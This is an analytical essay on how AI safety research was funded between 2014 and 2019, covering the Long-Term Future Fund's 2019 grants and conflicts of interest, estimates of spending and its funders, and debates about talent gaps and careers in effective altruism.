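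Turner's method penalised an action according to how much it changed the machine's ability to achieve other goals. The penalty is small for bending some wire on a desk, which hardly affects what the machine could do next, and large for seizing a factory, which would help it do almost anything. This approach is attractive because the programmer doesn't have to list every kind of damage in advance.

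Habryka recommended $30,000, although he thought impact measures were very unlikely to help with the central problems of AI safety. Several researchers he had spoken to agreed with him, but others he trusted were excited about the research. He wrote that without their support he would probably not have recommended the grant, or would have made it smaller. He was impressed by how Turner worked. Turner had taught himself the mathematics from textbooks, published his notes on Less Wrong, asked for criticism early and started on an open problem before he had finished studying. He was soon collaborating with safety researchers at DeepMind.

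This was a sensible way to choose whom to fund early in a career, because good habits can outlast a bad first idea. It also made the grant very hard to assess, since success would prove right the researchers who had praised the work, but Habryka could still say after a failure that he had paid for the habits. Turner finished his doctorate and later joined Google DeepMind, which fits Habryka's view of him, though he was already working with DeepMind's researchers as a student and might have done so without the $30,000.

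### Harry Potter for mathematicians

The most disputed application came from Mikhail Yagudin, who asked for $28,000 to give away copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky had published online. The organisers of two mathematics competitions for school pupils, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg, had agreed to hand out the books as prizes. There would be about 650 sets at about $43 each, with about 2,000 pages across four hardback volumes in each set.

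Habryka divided the case into three questions. He first asked how the book affects its readers, and said that many of the people he most respected in the field had entered it through the book, including some of the fund's grantees and managers. He then asked whether olympiad competitors were the right readers. He thought so, because they were exceptionally able and hadn't yet chosen a university or a career. Finally, he asked whether the team could deliver the books. This was the weakest part of the case, since he didn't know Yagudin, but the team was working with people who had already printed the book in Russian.

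The evidence for the first answer is poor, because people who loved the book and joined the field are easy to find, while those who read it and did something else are not. Morgan, a reader of the report, argued that if the aim was to interest young people in effective altruism, other books explained it directly and cost less, and a recorded lecture cost nothing. Morgan added that medallists at a mathematics olympiad needed the lesson least if the aim was to teach reasoning, and feared that newcomers who saw the grant would conclude that the movement had given up on evidence.

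Habryka replied that he did not want to recruit schoolchildren to a movement and thought it would be wrong to try. He wanted gifted people to think more clearly and to think about the long-term future. He had taught at summer camps for such pupils and believed that mathematical talent didn't guarantee good judgement elsewhere. The cheaper books were not a real alternative either, because the organisers had read and liked the Harry Potter story and would not have handed out something that looked like advocacy. Other readers suggested printing just the first chapters, since a 2,000-page parcel might put people off. Habryka thought a complete set would make a better impression, but admitted the choice was close.

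Another commenter cited a 2018 study by Agarwal and Gaule, which found that gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from America's ten best mathematics departments. That supports Habryka's choice of readers but is not evidence about the book. The grant cost slightly less than the fund typically paid one independent researcher. It would have broken even if just one recipient in 650 had later spent an extra year on work as good as that researcher's, but nobody was planning to check whether any did.

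### Connor Flexman's research

The fund recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman to do independent research with Salvatier. Habryka wrote in the report that he was more hesitant about this grant than about most of his recommendations, because he was its main supporter on the committee, he and Flexman lived in the same group house, and he had seen no clear evidence of Flexman's ability that an outsider could check.

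Habryka relied instead on his own impression and on a strong recommendation from Salvatier, who had originally asked for money to hire Flexman himself. Habryka chose to pay Flexman directly so that Flexman could move to another project if the collaboration didn't work. This gave the young researcher valuable freedom, but it also meant he had no employer to notice if he was getting little done.

When a reader asked what "independent research" meant here, Habryka said that Flexman would probably study how experts pass on their skills. He added that Flexman had managed a small hedge fund, done research at Brown University and scored well in forecasting tournaments. Some of this was the kind of evidence the report lacked, and it would have made a better justification than the one he published.

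### Personal networks and conflicts of interest

Most of the broader criticism concerned applicants the managers did not know. Habryka had admitted that he turned down some plans that seemed good, because he could not judge the applicants without spending a lot of time. One reader replied that knowing or living near a manager should not be a key part of getting a grant.

Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with around six of the 14 grantees he had written about. A recommendation from someone he trusted counted for a lot, but so did good writing on a public forum, where anyone could post. One applicant had a reference from the economist Tyler Cowen, and Habryka gave it some weight although he and Cowen barely knew each other. This is a fair defence against the charge of favouring friends, but these routes to funding don't help a capable person in another country who has never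 heard of the forum.

Tegan McCaslin's grant shows that the preference for insiders was partly deliberate. She received $30,000 for her own research soon after leaving AI Impacts, the forecasting project. Habryka had read only a little of her work and said it wasn't the reason for the grant. He argued that helping someone the field already trusts find the right job takes fewer resources than spending years getting to know a stranger of equal ability. Low salaries had also left many people in the field without savings, so a researcher who lost a job might have to take the first one available. Both points are reasonable, but a fund that follows them will be quicker to help insiders find new roles than to help outsiders enter the field.

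Habryka calculated that properly assessing an unfamiliar applicant would take at least five hours and often ten. That would have added 250 to 500 hours to the 80 or so that the committee, whose members all had other jobs, had already spent on the round. Another reader thought it would not be unreasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to distribute nearly $1 million, and the arithmetic supports her. One commenter worked out that Habryka's estimate of the Centre's costs valued its staff's time at about $85 an hour. At that rate, 500 hours would cost $42,500, less than 5 per cent of the April total. The obstacle was finding people whose judgement the committee trusted, which was a general problem in the field.

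The managers' personal ties to grantees were numerous, and they disclosed many of them.

| Grantee | Amount | Round | Connection to a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Flexman | $20,000 | April | Shared a group house with Habryka |
| Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | April | Had co-founded a company with Zhu |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $150,000 | April | Technically Habryka's employer, because it handled administration for Less Wrong |
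| Stag Lynn | $23,000 | August | Was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him |
| Roam Research | $10,000 | August | Its chief executive was Zhu's friend and former housemate |
| Alexander Siegenfeld | $20,000 | August | Had been Zhu's friend since university |

Disclosing conflicts of interest let donors take them into account, but it did not remove the bias. The committee had told members to abstain from scoring where they had a conflict, yet Habryka was the main advocate for Flexman. For Lynn, the August report gave Habryka's favourable opinion as well as Zhu's, which was a better safeguard, though Habryka also knew Lynn.

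Zhu's explanations also gave readers much less information than Habryka's. In April he recommended $30,000 each for Srinivasan, Nikhil Kunapuli and David Girardo, who were all trying to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. In each case he wrote that the research looked promising and that he learned a lot whenever he talked with the researcher. MIRI's researchers were to assess the results. They were qualified, but they belonged to the same circle and shared its view of which questions mattered.

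### Rejected applicants

Habryka offered to explain his decisions publicly to anyone the fund had turned down, which no other large funder in the field did. ALLFED, which studied how to feed people after a global disaster, had asked for money to investigate a long and widespread loss of electricity, such as an extreme solar storm might cause. Using its own model, ALLFED estimated a better than 95 per cent chance that this work was more cost-effective than additional AI safety research. Habryka doubted that a disaster would prevent civilisation from recovering if even a tenth of humanity survived, so he gave the whole subject a lower priority. He also thought an organisation based mainly in Alaska would find it hard to recruit.

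The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had a milder disappointment, as Habryka had scored its application favourably but not highly. He admired its paper on the probability of nuclear war but thought its broader surveys repeated what others had written. Its founder, Seth Baum, replied that the fund's managers were judging policy work without much experience of policy, and that research crossing several disciplines tends to do badly with reviewers from any one of them. Although the fund had been created for the field, it was now having the same difficulty as the research councils. Baum proposed that outside experts review applications, and volunteered to be one.

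The third case was a hotel where people working on the movement's causes could live free for up to two years. It was in Blackpool, a cheap seaside town in northern England, and cost about $7,500 per person per year, so a typical $30,000 grant could have supported four residents for a year. Habryka liked the idea of a safety net for people taking risks with their careers. He worried that the hotel would gather young, dedicated and frustrated people in one isolated place, and that it lacked a permanent manager. By the time he published these comments he was inclined to support it in the next round, but it was not among the August grantees.

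### Grants the fund did not pay

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the final record of the round, lists two recommendations that the Centre did not approve. One was the $28,000 for the Harry Potter books. The other was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, who wanted to recover from burnout and help others avoid it. Critics had called her grant a reward for belonging to the right community. The Centre objected on legal grounds, because her application did not meet the requirements for a grant to an individual. She submitted a revised application in the next round, and the managers recommended it again.

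In August, another three recommended grants were not made. The Center for Applied Rationality, which the managers had recommended for a second $150,000, found funding elsewhere, as did one individual. The third applicant chose a different project.

### The cost of explaining

Habryka wrote most of the April report, which was many thousands of words long. Several readers thought it was more informative than anything other funders in the movement published, and some said it had made them trust the fund more. It drew close to 200 comments, a few of them contemptuous. One reader warned that if managers had to defend every grant against hostile questions, they would stop publishing their reasons.

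Habryka said that he was happy with the discussion overall, but the long explanations did not continue. He had hoped to publish detailed accounts of the November 2019 grants, but they had not appeared when the fund announced its next round. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2020 grants and recommendations* (2020), one of the fund's managers apologised for giving shorter reasons than before. He said that the pandemic had upset his plans, and that he had decided to spend less time on the fund because he had become less excited about what it could add.

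Donors got even less information about results. When a reader asked in April 2019 how the fund would follow up on its grants, Habryka replied that the managers didn't have time to do so systematically. When grantees applied again, the managers would look at what they had achieved, so the fund would learn least about those who gave up and didn't reapply.

### How the grantees did

Two years later Nuño Sempere, a researcher who worked with the software developer Ozzie Gooen, tried to fill this gap in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (June 2021). He examined the committee's first two rounds, in November 2018 and April 2019. For each grantee he briefly searched Google, Less Wrong and the movement's forum, and compared what he found with what he thought the grant could reasonably have achieved. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. Gooen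 had received money in both rounds.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants therefore met or exceeded his expectations. The success rate was 48 per cent if all six grants in the bottom row failed, and 74 per cent if they all succeeded. The uncertainty is larger when measured in money, because those six grants account for more than a third of the total. Even 48 per cent looks respectable for a fund that backed so many unproven people, including some its own managers had doubts about.

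Sempere made the judgements alone and quickly. He did not interview the grantees, so someone who spent a year advising colleagues in private would look the same to him as someone who had done nothing. He also judged results against what was expected of each grant, so a student whom the fund paid to learn machine learning could meet expectations by learning it, even if the student never used it to make AI safer. Since Sempere had no comparable group of rejected applicants, he could not tell how many of the successful grantees would have done the same work without the fund.

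## How much was spent from 2014 to 2019, and who supplied it

Sebastian Farquhar estimated that spending on AI safety was about $1.75 million in 2014 and had nearly quadrupled by 2016. His estimates appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog in February 2017 and in a guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

| Year | Estimated spending on AI safety | Change from the year before |
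|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | – |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | +87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | +100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | +60% |

### What Farquhar counted

Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. A group qualified if it described its work that way or if people in the field told him it belonged. Where only part of a group's work qualified, he estimated the qualifying share from its list of projects. This is probably why his 2014 total is below the roughly $2.2 million that Open Philanthropy thought MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had between them, since the institute also studied other risks. He left out near-term AI policy and computer scientists who worked on checking or controlling software for other reasons, even if their results might help.

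In 2014 those two institutes did almost all the work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety. MIRI's budget alone was $1.75 million that year, as much as the whole field had spent in 2014, but only 27 per cent of the 2016 total.

He tried to count money in the year the work it funded took place. Because universities take months to release a grant, he assumed that the winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of each award in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. This puts about $2.5 million of the $6.7 million in awards into 2016. If he had counted the awards in full when the institute announced them, his total would have been about $10 million for 2015 and $4.1 million for 2016, a fall of nearly 60 per cent. His table instead shows spending doubling in 2016.

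The growth was also uneven. Budgets for AI strategy rose by only about 20 per cent in 2016. Farquhar warned that a "funding cliff" was possible in 2018, when the grants supporting the competition's winners and the Future of Humanity Institute were due to end. He called his 2017 figure a very loose guess, and it was out of date within weeks because Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant in March 2017.

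### From 2017 to 2019

The usual figure for 2019 is $40 million, from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which also covers other risks.

| Area | Estimate for 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $41 million | 45% |
| AI | $40 million | 43% |
| Other global catastrophic risks, including extreme climate change | $11 million | 12% |
| Total | $92 million | 100% |

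This was 22 per cent of the $416 million that 80,000 Hours attributed to effective altruism that year. Global health received twice as much as all three areas combined.

The $10.5 million and $40 million figures count different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure two years' growth. Farquhar included work according to its purpose, whoever paid for it, so he counted company researchers and university centres. 80,000 Hours included only people and foundations that gave explicitly as effective altruists. The Leverhulme Trust's money for Cambridge could therefore appear in Farquhar's series but not in the 2019 estimate. The biosecurity figure excludes governments and the Gates Foundation, so it is also far from a total for the field.

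80,000 Hours described its numbers as extremely rough. It averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, made some small adjustments, and added a guess of $30 million a year for all other donors to the long-term future or to building the movement. It divided that $30 million among the areas based on its impressions.

What organisations actually spent gives a check on this, though an incomplete one.

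| Organisation | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $3.75 million | $6 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $1.45 million | $2 million |
| Ought | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| AI Impacts | – | $0.32 million |

The first three spent $5.7 million in 2018 and $9 million in 2019, a rise of 58 per cent. AI Impacts brings the 2019 total to $9.3 million. Including the $10 million instalment paid to OpenAI that year raises it to $19.3 million, and including a fifth of the five-year grant to CSET, Georgetown's policy centre, raises it to about $30 million. That total still omits the Future of Humanity Institute, professors with their own grants and independent researchers. A figure of $40 million for 2019 is therefore plausible, but only if all the OpenAI and CSET money counts as AI safety spending.

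The organisations working on several risks at once were small. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk spent about £800,000 in the 2018–19 financial year. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spent $250,000 in 2019, the same amount a single donor, Gordon Irlam, had given it in December 2018.

### Who supplied it

Musk was probably the largest single source of AI safety funding in 2016. He had provided about five-sixths of the money for the 2015 competition, so on Farquhar's schedule roughly $2.1 million of his gift reached researchers in 2016, a little under a third of all AI safety spending that year.

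By 2019 Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder. In 80,000 Hours' figures, spending on the three areas of risk, movement-building and a small amount of other long-term work comes to about $120 million. Subtracting the $30 million guessed for other donors leaves about $90 million from Open Philanthropy.

| Funder | Amount, 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $90 million | 75% |
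| Jaan Tallinn, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $3.6 million | 3% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $1.8 million | 1.5% |
| All other donors | about $25 million | 20.5% |

The bottom row is the guessed total minus the contributions of the two identifiable funders, so it is unreliable. But the guess would have to be very wrong to change the ranking. Open Philanthropy's share would be 86 per cent if other donors gave only $15 million, and 60 per cent if they gave $60 million.

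Open Philanthropy's share was smaller at some of the specialist institutes. It was giving MIRI about $2.3 million a year, or 38 per cent of what MIRI spent in 2019. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $600,000 and the December appeal raised about the same, each roughly a tenth of MIRI's spending. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000, less than 1 per cent. Other gifts and savings covered the rest. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Open Philanthropy's original grant averaged $1.1 million a year, a little over half of the 2019 budget.

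### Awards are not spending

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was announced as $30 million, nearly three times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field in 2017. It was paid at $10 million a year, which was about equal to the forecast. Neither figure measures OpenAI's spending on safety. Farquhar thought OpenAI had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, which at his assumed cost would be $150,000 to $450,000 a year. A total for the field in 2017 could reasonably use any of these three figures, depending on whether it counts what donors promised, what they paid or the safety work that the money funded.

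Grant databases record awards, which vary a lot from year to year. *Effective Altruism* (2021), a set of slides on research funding, totals the Open Philanthropy grants that probably went to research across all causes, not only existential risk.

| Year | Grants | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 27 | $22.4 million |
| 2017 | 45 | $57.7 million |
| 2018 | 52 | $38.6 million |
| 2019 | 63 | $122.5 million |

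The number of grants rose steadily, but the total amount granted fell by a third in 2018 and then more than tripled. These swings reflect when Open Philanthropy signed its biggest commitments and show very little about how many researchers were at work.

80,000 Hours averaged over three years for this reason, but that is too short for a five-year grant. The $55 million grant to CSET adds $18.3 million a year to the average, although it funded only $11 million of work a year. If 80,000 Hours filed the CSET and OpenAI grants wholly under AI, together they account for $28 million of the $40 million, so the total depends heavily on how one counts them.

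| Treatment of the two grants | AI total for 2019 |
|---|---|
| As published | $40 million |
| CSET grant spread over its five years | about $33 million |
| CSET left out, as mostly nearer-term policy | about $22 million |
| CSET and OpenAI both left out | about $12 million |

The biosecurity figure has the same problem. It is a three-year average, but it includes two three-year grants to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which together cover six years of support. The grants add nearly $12 million a year to the average, about twice what they provided in any one year. Correcting for that alone would lower the figure to about $35 million.

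The breakdown by cause also depends on how grants are labelled. Open Philanthropy classified its general support for the Future of Life Institute, $450,000 over 2017 to 2019, under global catastrophic risks, although much of the institute's work was on AI. That sum is too small to affect the breakdown noticeably. But the Future of Humanity Institute's 2018 grant covered both AI and biosecurity, and putting it all under one heading would move several million dollars a year from one category to another.

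### Regranted money

Regranted money can appear in several lists. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 for the 2015 competition is in its own grants database, in the Future of Life Institute's list of awards, and in the budgets of the groups that won them. AI Impacts gives the example of the joint Oxford and Cambridge strategy centre, which Farquhar listed under the Future of Humanity Institute and not the Future of Life Institute, to avoid counting it twice. He thought there was enough regranting that he might have missed other double counting.

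Tallinn's $5 million gift to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative shows how much double counting can inflate the total. The initiative later passed about $2 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made about $2 million in grants in 2019. Adding the three amounts gives about $9 million. If the fund's money came from the original gift, the true figure is $5 million, some of which was still unspent.

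Counting only what the original donors gave, or only what the final recipients spent, avoids double counting. Farquhar counted recipients' spending, while 80,000 Hours counted donors' giving. The 80,000 Hours guess of $30 million has no published list behind it, so an outsider can't tell whether it includes money that Open Philanthropy had already given to an intermediary.

### Company payrolls

Farquhar assumed that each safety researcher in a company cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, and based his count of them on conversations. He thought that at the end of 2016 DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, and that OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, had 0.5 to 1.5. If he meant 0.5 to 1.5 each, the total was four to seven researchers, at a cost of $1.2 million to $2.1 million a year. At $600,000 each, which is not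 absurd for a senior researcher who uses a lot of computing, they would cost $2.4 million to $4.2 million, which is large compared with a forecast of $10.5 million.

Spending can also rise because researchers are paid more, even if no more research is done. Several leading researchers had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar estimated that moving from a lightly funded non-profit post to OpenAI raised a researcher's cost about tenfold. If that researcher had cost $30,000, the field's total spending would rise by $270,000 with no additional people working on the problem. He allowed that the same researcher might also be ten times as valuable at DeepMind.

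The $40 million figure from 80,000 Hours counts donations, so it excludes company payroll, except for whatever Open Philanthropy's grant covered at OpenAI. It therefore omits DeepMind's safety team, which was substantial by 2019.

### What holds on every count

Spending on AI safety grew at least fivefold between 2014 and 2019. The entire field spent $1.75 million in 2014, while just four organisations spent $9.3 million in 2019. This comparison doesn't rely on a grant database or on estimated salaries. It is unclear how far growth exceeded fivefold. The published figures imply growth of about 23 times, most of it due to the two largest grants.

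Open Philanthropy was the largest donor by 2019 however one counts the donations. It is also fairly safe to say that it supplied most of the money for existential-risk work as a whole. For AI alone, it supplied a large majority if the grants to OpenAI and CSET are included. Without those grants, its share was about half, so it is doubtful that it supplied a majority. The pooled funds and Tallinn's programmes were small by any count, though these totals don't measure how much good each dollar did.

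These figures can't show whether AI or biosecurity received more, because the two totals differ by only $1 million and each contains errors of several million. A fair estimate of company payrolls might reverse their order. The year-by-year pattern is just as uncertain, since 2016 can look like a high or a low year depending on whether one counts money awarded or money spent. The balance between technical and policy work depends mostly on CSET, which alone could account for more than a quarter of the 2019 total.

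Open Philanthropy's public grants for AI safety came to about $400 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. That is about ten times 80,000 Hours' estimate for all effective altruist donors in 2019.

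## How the money shaped careers

80,000 Hours opened in Oxford in 2011 and soon became known for its unusual advice to take a well-paid job and donate much of the income, which was called earning to give. This made sense while the field was small. Early in 2011 the Singularity Institute paid Anna Salamon $36,000 a year, so a programmer who gave away $40,000 could pay for a researcher like her. A gift of that size equalled about 2 per cent of all spending on AI safety in 2014, but by 2019 it was 0.1 per cent of what effective altruists gave to work on AI.

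### Less earning to give

80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) told readers that too many of them were aiming to earn to give. It defined a cause as short of a particular talent if adding one more paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than adding the same salary to the budget. For example, a laboratory that pays its researchers $80,000 a year is short of researchers if another good one would produce two useful papers a year, while an extra $80,000 in funding would produce only half a paper.

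AI safety was one of the main examples of a field that lacked researchers more than money. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had won large academic grants but might not be able to fill the posts these funded. Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for the best proposals in the 2015 competition. 80,000 Hours knew of other rich people, some of them billionaires, who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones. Higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested.

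A footnote gave a more general reason. Donors can't judge a researcher's progress on a vague question about future machines as easily as they can count malaria nets, so they have to find researchers who care about the answer as much as they do. When they run out of such people, they must either pay far more for close supervision or fund something easier to check. Open Philanthropy's later worry about relabelled research fits this argument well.

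The 2015 competition was weaker evidence of a shortage of good applicants than it seemed, because its small grants of $130,000 a project may have put good ones off. There might have been no shortage at $500,000 a project.

80,000 Hours also expected the imbalance to grow. It forecast that people earning to give would donate ten times as much within a couple of years, and that Open Philanthropy, with perhaps $8 billion to give away, would soon grant hundreds of millions a year. The first forecast was probably far too high. Two years later, 22 people earning to give said they expected their donations to grow by 28 per cent a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes more than nine years. But Open Philanthropy's grants did grow quickly, and one foundation of that size was enough to change the advice.

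80,000 Hours still recommended earning to give to some people, such as those who had a strong talent for trading or start-ups or couldn't yet decide which cause to support. It also accepted that campaigns against factory farming had plenty of volunteers but too little money to hire them.

### What employers said a recruit was worth

80,000 Hours then tried to measure the shortage by surveying leaders of effective altruist organisations. It got answers from 38 people for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and from 37 for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

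In 2018 each leader thought of a typical recent recruit and named the sum that would make up for that person "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". In 2017 leaders instead imagined that the person had not been available for anyone to hire until three years later.

| Recruit | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | Middle 80 per cent of answers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
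| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.21 million |

The typical junior recruit was a research assistant, an events organiser, an administrator or a web developer. 80,000 Hours considered the two years' answers very similar, although the median for senior recruits had tripled and the average had fallen from $8.2 million to $7.4 million. Fewer than 30 people answered each time, so a few changed answers could move the median a long way. The new wording may also have raised the figures, since losing a colleague causes disruption that a recruit's late arrival doesn't.

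An applicant could easily misread the numbers. Suppose a research assistant is worth $300,000 a year to an institute, after her salary, and the runner-up for her job would have been worth $250,000. Over three years, losing her would leave the institute $900,000 worse off if it could not replace her, but $150,000 worse off if the runner-up could start immediately. The question was unclear about which case to imagine. A new applicant about as good as the runner-up adds almost nothing to an institute with only one vacancy, however much it values the person it hired.

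Leaders gave less dramatic answers to other questions. In 2017, 18 leaders estimated that their organisations could do, on average, 36 per cent more good over three years with twice the funding, and 48 per cent more with twice the pool of applicants. In 2018, leaders rated their shortage of talent at 2.8 and their shortage of funding at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. By these measures, people were scarcer than money, but extra money would still have helped a good deal.

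Another result would have discouraged long training if anybody had acted on it. Half the leaders who answered said they would give up two equally good people arriving two years later for one arriving now. This implies that work done now is worth about 1.41 times as much as the same work done a year later, a discount rate of about 41 per cent a year. At that rate, a five-year doctorate would have to make someone more than five times as useful to be worth the wait. Open Philanthropy was funding such doctorates at the time. 80,000 Hours called the implied rates astonishingly high and advised readers against changing their plans because of them.

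### The corrections

Readers immediately asked why organisations hired so slowly and turned so many people down if a junior employee was worth several hundred thousand dollars. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (October 2018) tried to answer them. It estimated that the organisations had made 30 to 50 hires in the past year. It also pointed to the risks of hiring, since many new employees leave before their work makes up for the resources spent finding and managing them, and a manager may need a long time to trust someone with important work.

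Even 50 hires was a small number compared with the movement's membership. A 2017 survey reached 1,450 people who considered themselves at least loosely effective altruists, and 50 hires would have been about 3 per cent of that group. The dollar figures were easier to remember than 80,000 Hours' warning in the 2018 report that most people were not suited to these jobs.

80,000 Hours later admitted in a follow-up post that the confusion about "talent gaps" was partly its own fault. In April 2019 it added a note to the 2015 article and both surveys, recommending that people discuss the specific skills a problem needs rather than talent in general. In a May 2019 note, it told job seekers, funders and employers that the precise values were not a reliable guide to their decisions. Its article *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* lists possible explanations for the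 high figures, the first being that the estimates might be wrong.

The survey respondents were employers, who had good reason to want more applicants. Three of the 2018 respondents worked at 80,000 Hours and four at Open Philanthropy, which recommended $510,000 in general support for the career-advice organisation that year, according to Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours*. Their answers may still have been sincere, but nobody had surveyed the rejected applicants, who also knew something about the labour market.

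### Two views of the same labour market

Open Philanthropy made hiring one of its top priorities for 2018. In February it advertised for generalist research analysts to help investigate causes and evaluate past grants. According to Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, the selection process began with a résumé check, three paid tests done at home and an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a three-month trial in person. The 12 who took part received a salary, health insurance and help with housing, and anyone who did not get an offer at the end was entitled to three months' severance pay.

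Open Philanthropy hired four of the twelve trialists, and a fifth person who did so well on the tests that it hired them without a trial. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share Open Philanthropy's aims, so at most one in twenty of them got a job. Muehlhauser concluded that the supply of talent was good and that Open Philanthropy was bad at assessing and using it. The hiring team usually couldn't tell who suited the work until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new, so the team had no finished examples to show the trialists. The trialists also found the programme more stressful than the team had expected.

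In February 2019 a young German-trained medical researcher described the same job market from an applicant's perspective in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published under a pseudonym. The researcher reported 20 applications and no offers, despite having ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers before graduating. The researcher imagined the movement later explaining that "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people." The applications took the equivalent of seven or eight weeks of full-time work, and only four of them were paid for even in part.

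The 20 rejections include three applications the author abandoned (one because of visa trouble), one to an employer that decided to hire nobody, and one for a grant rather than a job. The post describes one person's experience, but it mentions several others with similar records who had applied at least five times without success, and Open Philanthropy's own figures make the story believable.

A commenter on the post also lived in Germany and had also failed Open Philanthropy's test on writing up notes of a conversation, but won a place on the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute had turned the medical researcher down after a second test. The commenter had recently worked for the Effective Altruism Foundation and had spent between a tenth and a half of their available savings on a week in San Francisco asking for advice. Perhaps the institute preferred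 the stronger candidate, but an applicant without savings or contacts could not have prepared in the same way.

Talk of talent gaps may have led people to apply to too few kinds of employer. One participant in the discussion had assumed that effective altruist organisations would be easy to join, and that a job at one was the only useful thing they could do immediately, since the alternatives needed more training. Government departments and ordinary university laboratories could hire far more people, but working there did not feel like success.

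### Talent, vetting or management

People in the movement explained the contradiction in three main ways, and each explanation suggested a different use for the next dollar.

If suitable people were scarce, funders should pay to train more of them. Scarcity is a better explanation for specialist work than for other work. When leaders chose the skills that effective altruism as a whole would need over five years, 23 picked experts in government and policy and 19 picked technical experts in AI. Nobody picked philosophers, web developers or people with great enthusiasm for effective altruism, of whom the movement already had plenty. A clever generalist could therefore read that the field needed talent but find little demand for her own skills.

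"EA is vetting-constrained", a forum post of March 2019, put a name to the view that vetting was in short supply, which implied that funders should pay for more people to judge candidates. Open Philanthropy's experience supports this view, since its team needed months to assess people it was already paying. Among the 58 applicants who did best on its tests, 90 per cent had heard about the job through several sources in its existing networks, and none had come from an unsolicited approach to a stranger. The Long-Term Future Fund also relied on people it knew because checking others took so long. When assessment takes this long, an applicant whom somebody already knows has a large advantage over an equally good outsider.

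The third possibility was that there were too few managers. Operations and management were the skills leaders mentioned most often in 2018, for their own organisations and the movement combined. Muehlhauser wrote that his employer needed better-defined work and better training materials before it could take on most of even the strongest applicants, and that preparing these could take years. Neither more applicants nor a better test would have solved that problem.

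For generalist jobs, the evidence favours the second and third explanations over the first. Those two are hard to separate because the people who can assess a beginner's research are usually the ones who would have to supervise it. These people were themselves scarce, so 80,000 Hours was right that there was a talent shortage, but a recent graduate could do little to relieve it quickly. An institute that doubled its staff in a year would have had to leave much of the supervision to people it had just hired.

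### The routes that money opened

Funders could pay beginners to learn, though they could not quickly produce experienced managers. By 2019, someone who wanted to work on existential risk could earn a living in several ways that had hardly existed five years earlier.

| Route | Pay or support | Length | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship | $40,000 a year, plus tuition and expenses | Up to five years | Belonged to the student, but guaranteed no job afterwards |
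| Research Scholars Programme, Oxford | University salary | Two years | Fixed-term contract at an institute that later could not hire |
| Grant for independent research | Typically about $30,000 | Often about a year | No employer, and a new application when the money ran out |
| Hotel in Blackpool | Free housing, at a cost of about $7,500 a year | Up to two years | Depended on the hotel's own appeals for money |
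| Safety team at an AI company | Cost the company about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing | Open-ended | Regular employment, but on the company's agenda |

The fellowship suited someone who already had a place on a good doctoral programme. Other doctoral students relied on what their university paid. One Oxford student, who received £15,000 a year, had asked the Long-Term Future Fund to supplement it.

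The Research Scholars Programme was for people who didn't yet know what to study. It gave them a salary, experienced colleagues and permission to try several subjects, which was close to what the medical researcher had wanted. That applicant spent 50 hours on the application, and the successful commenter spent 30. But after the 2020 hiring freeze, the institute could not easily keep its younger staff.

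A grant for independent research bypassed the university. It could reach someone within a few months, and it let a student such as Alex Turner stop teaching and work on his thesis. But recipients had no line manager, and often no sick pay or colleagues. If vetting was the bottleneck, small grants made it worse in one respect, because each year's recipients had to be assessed again when they reapplied.

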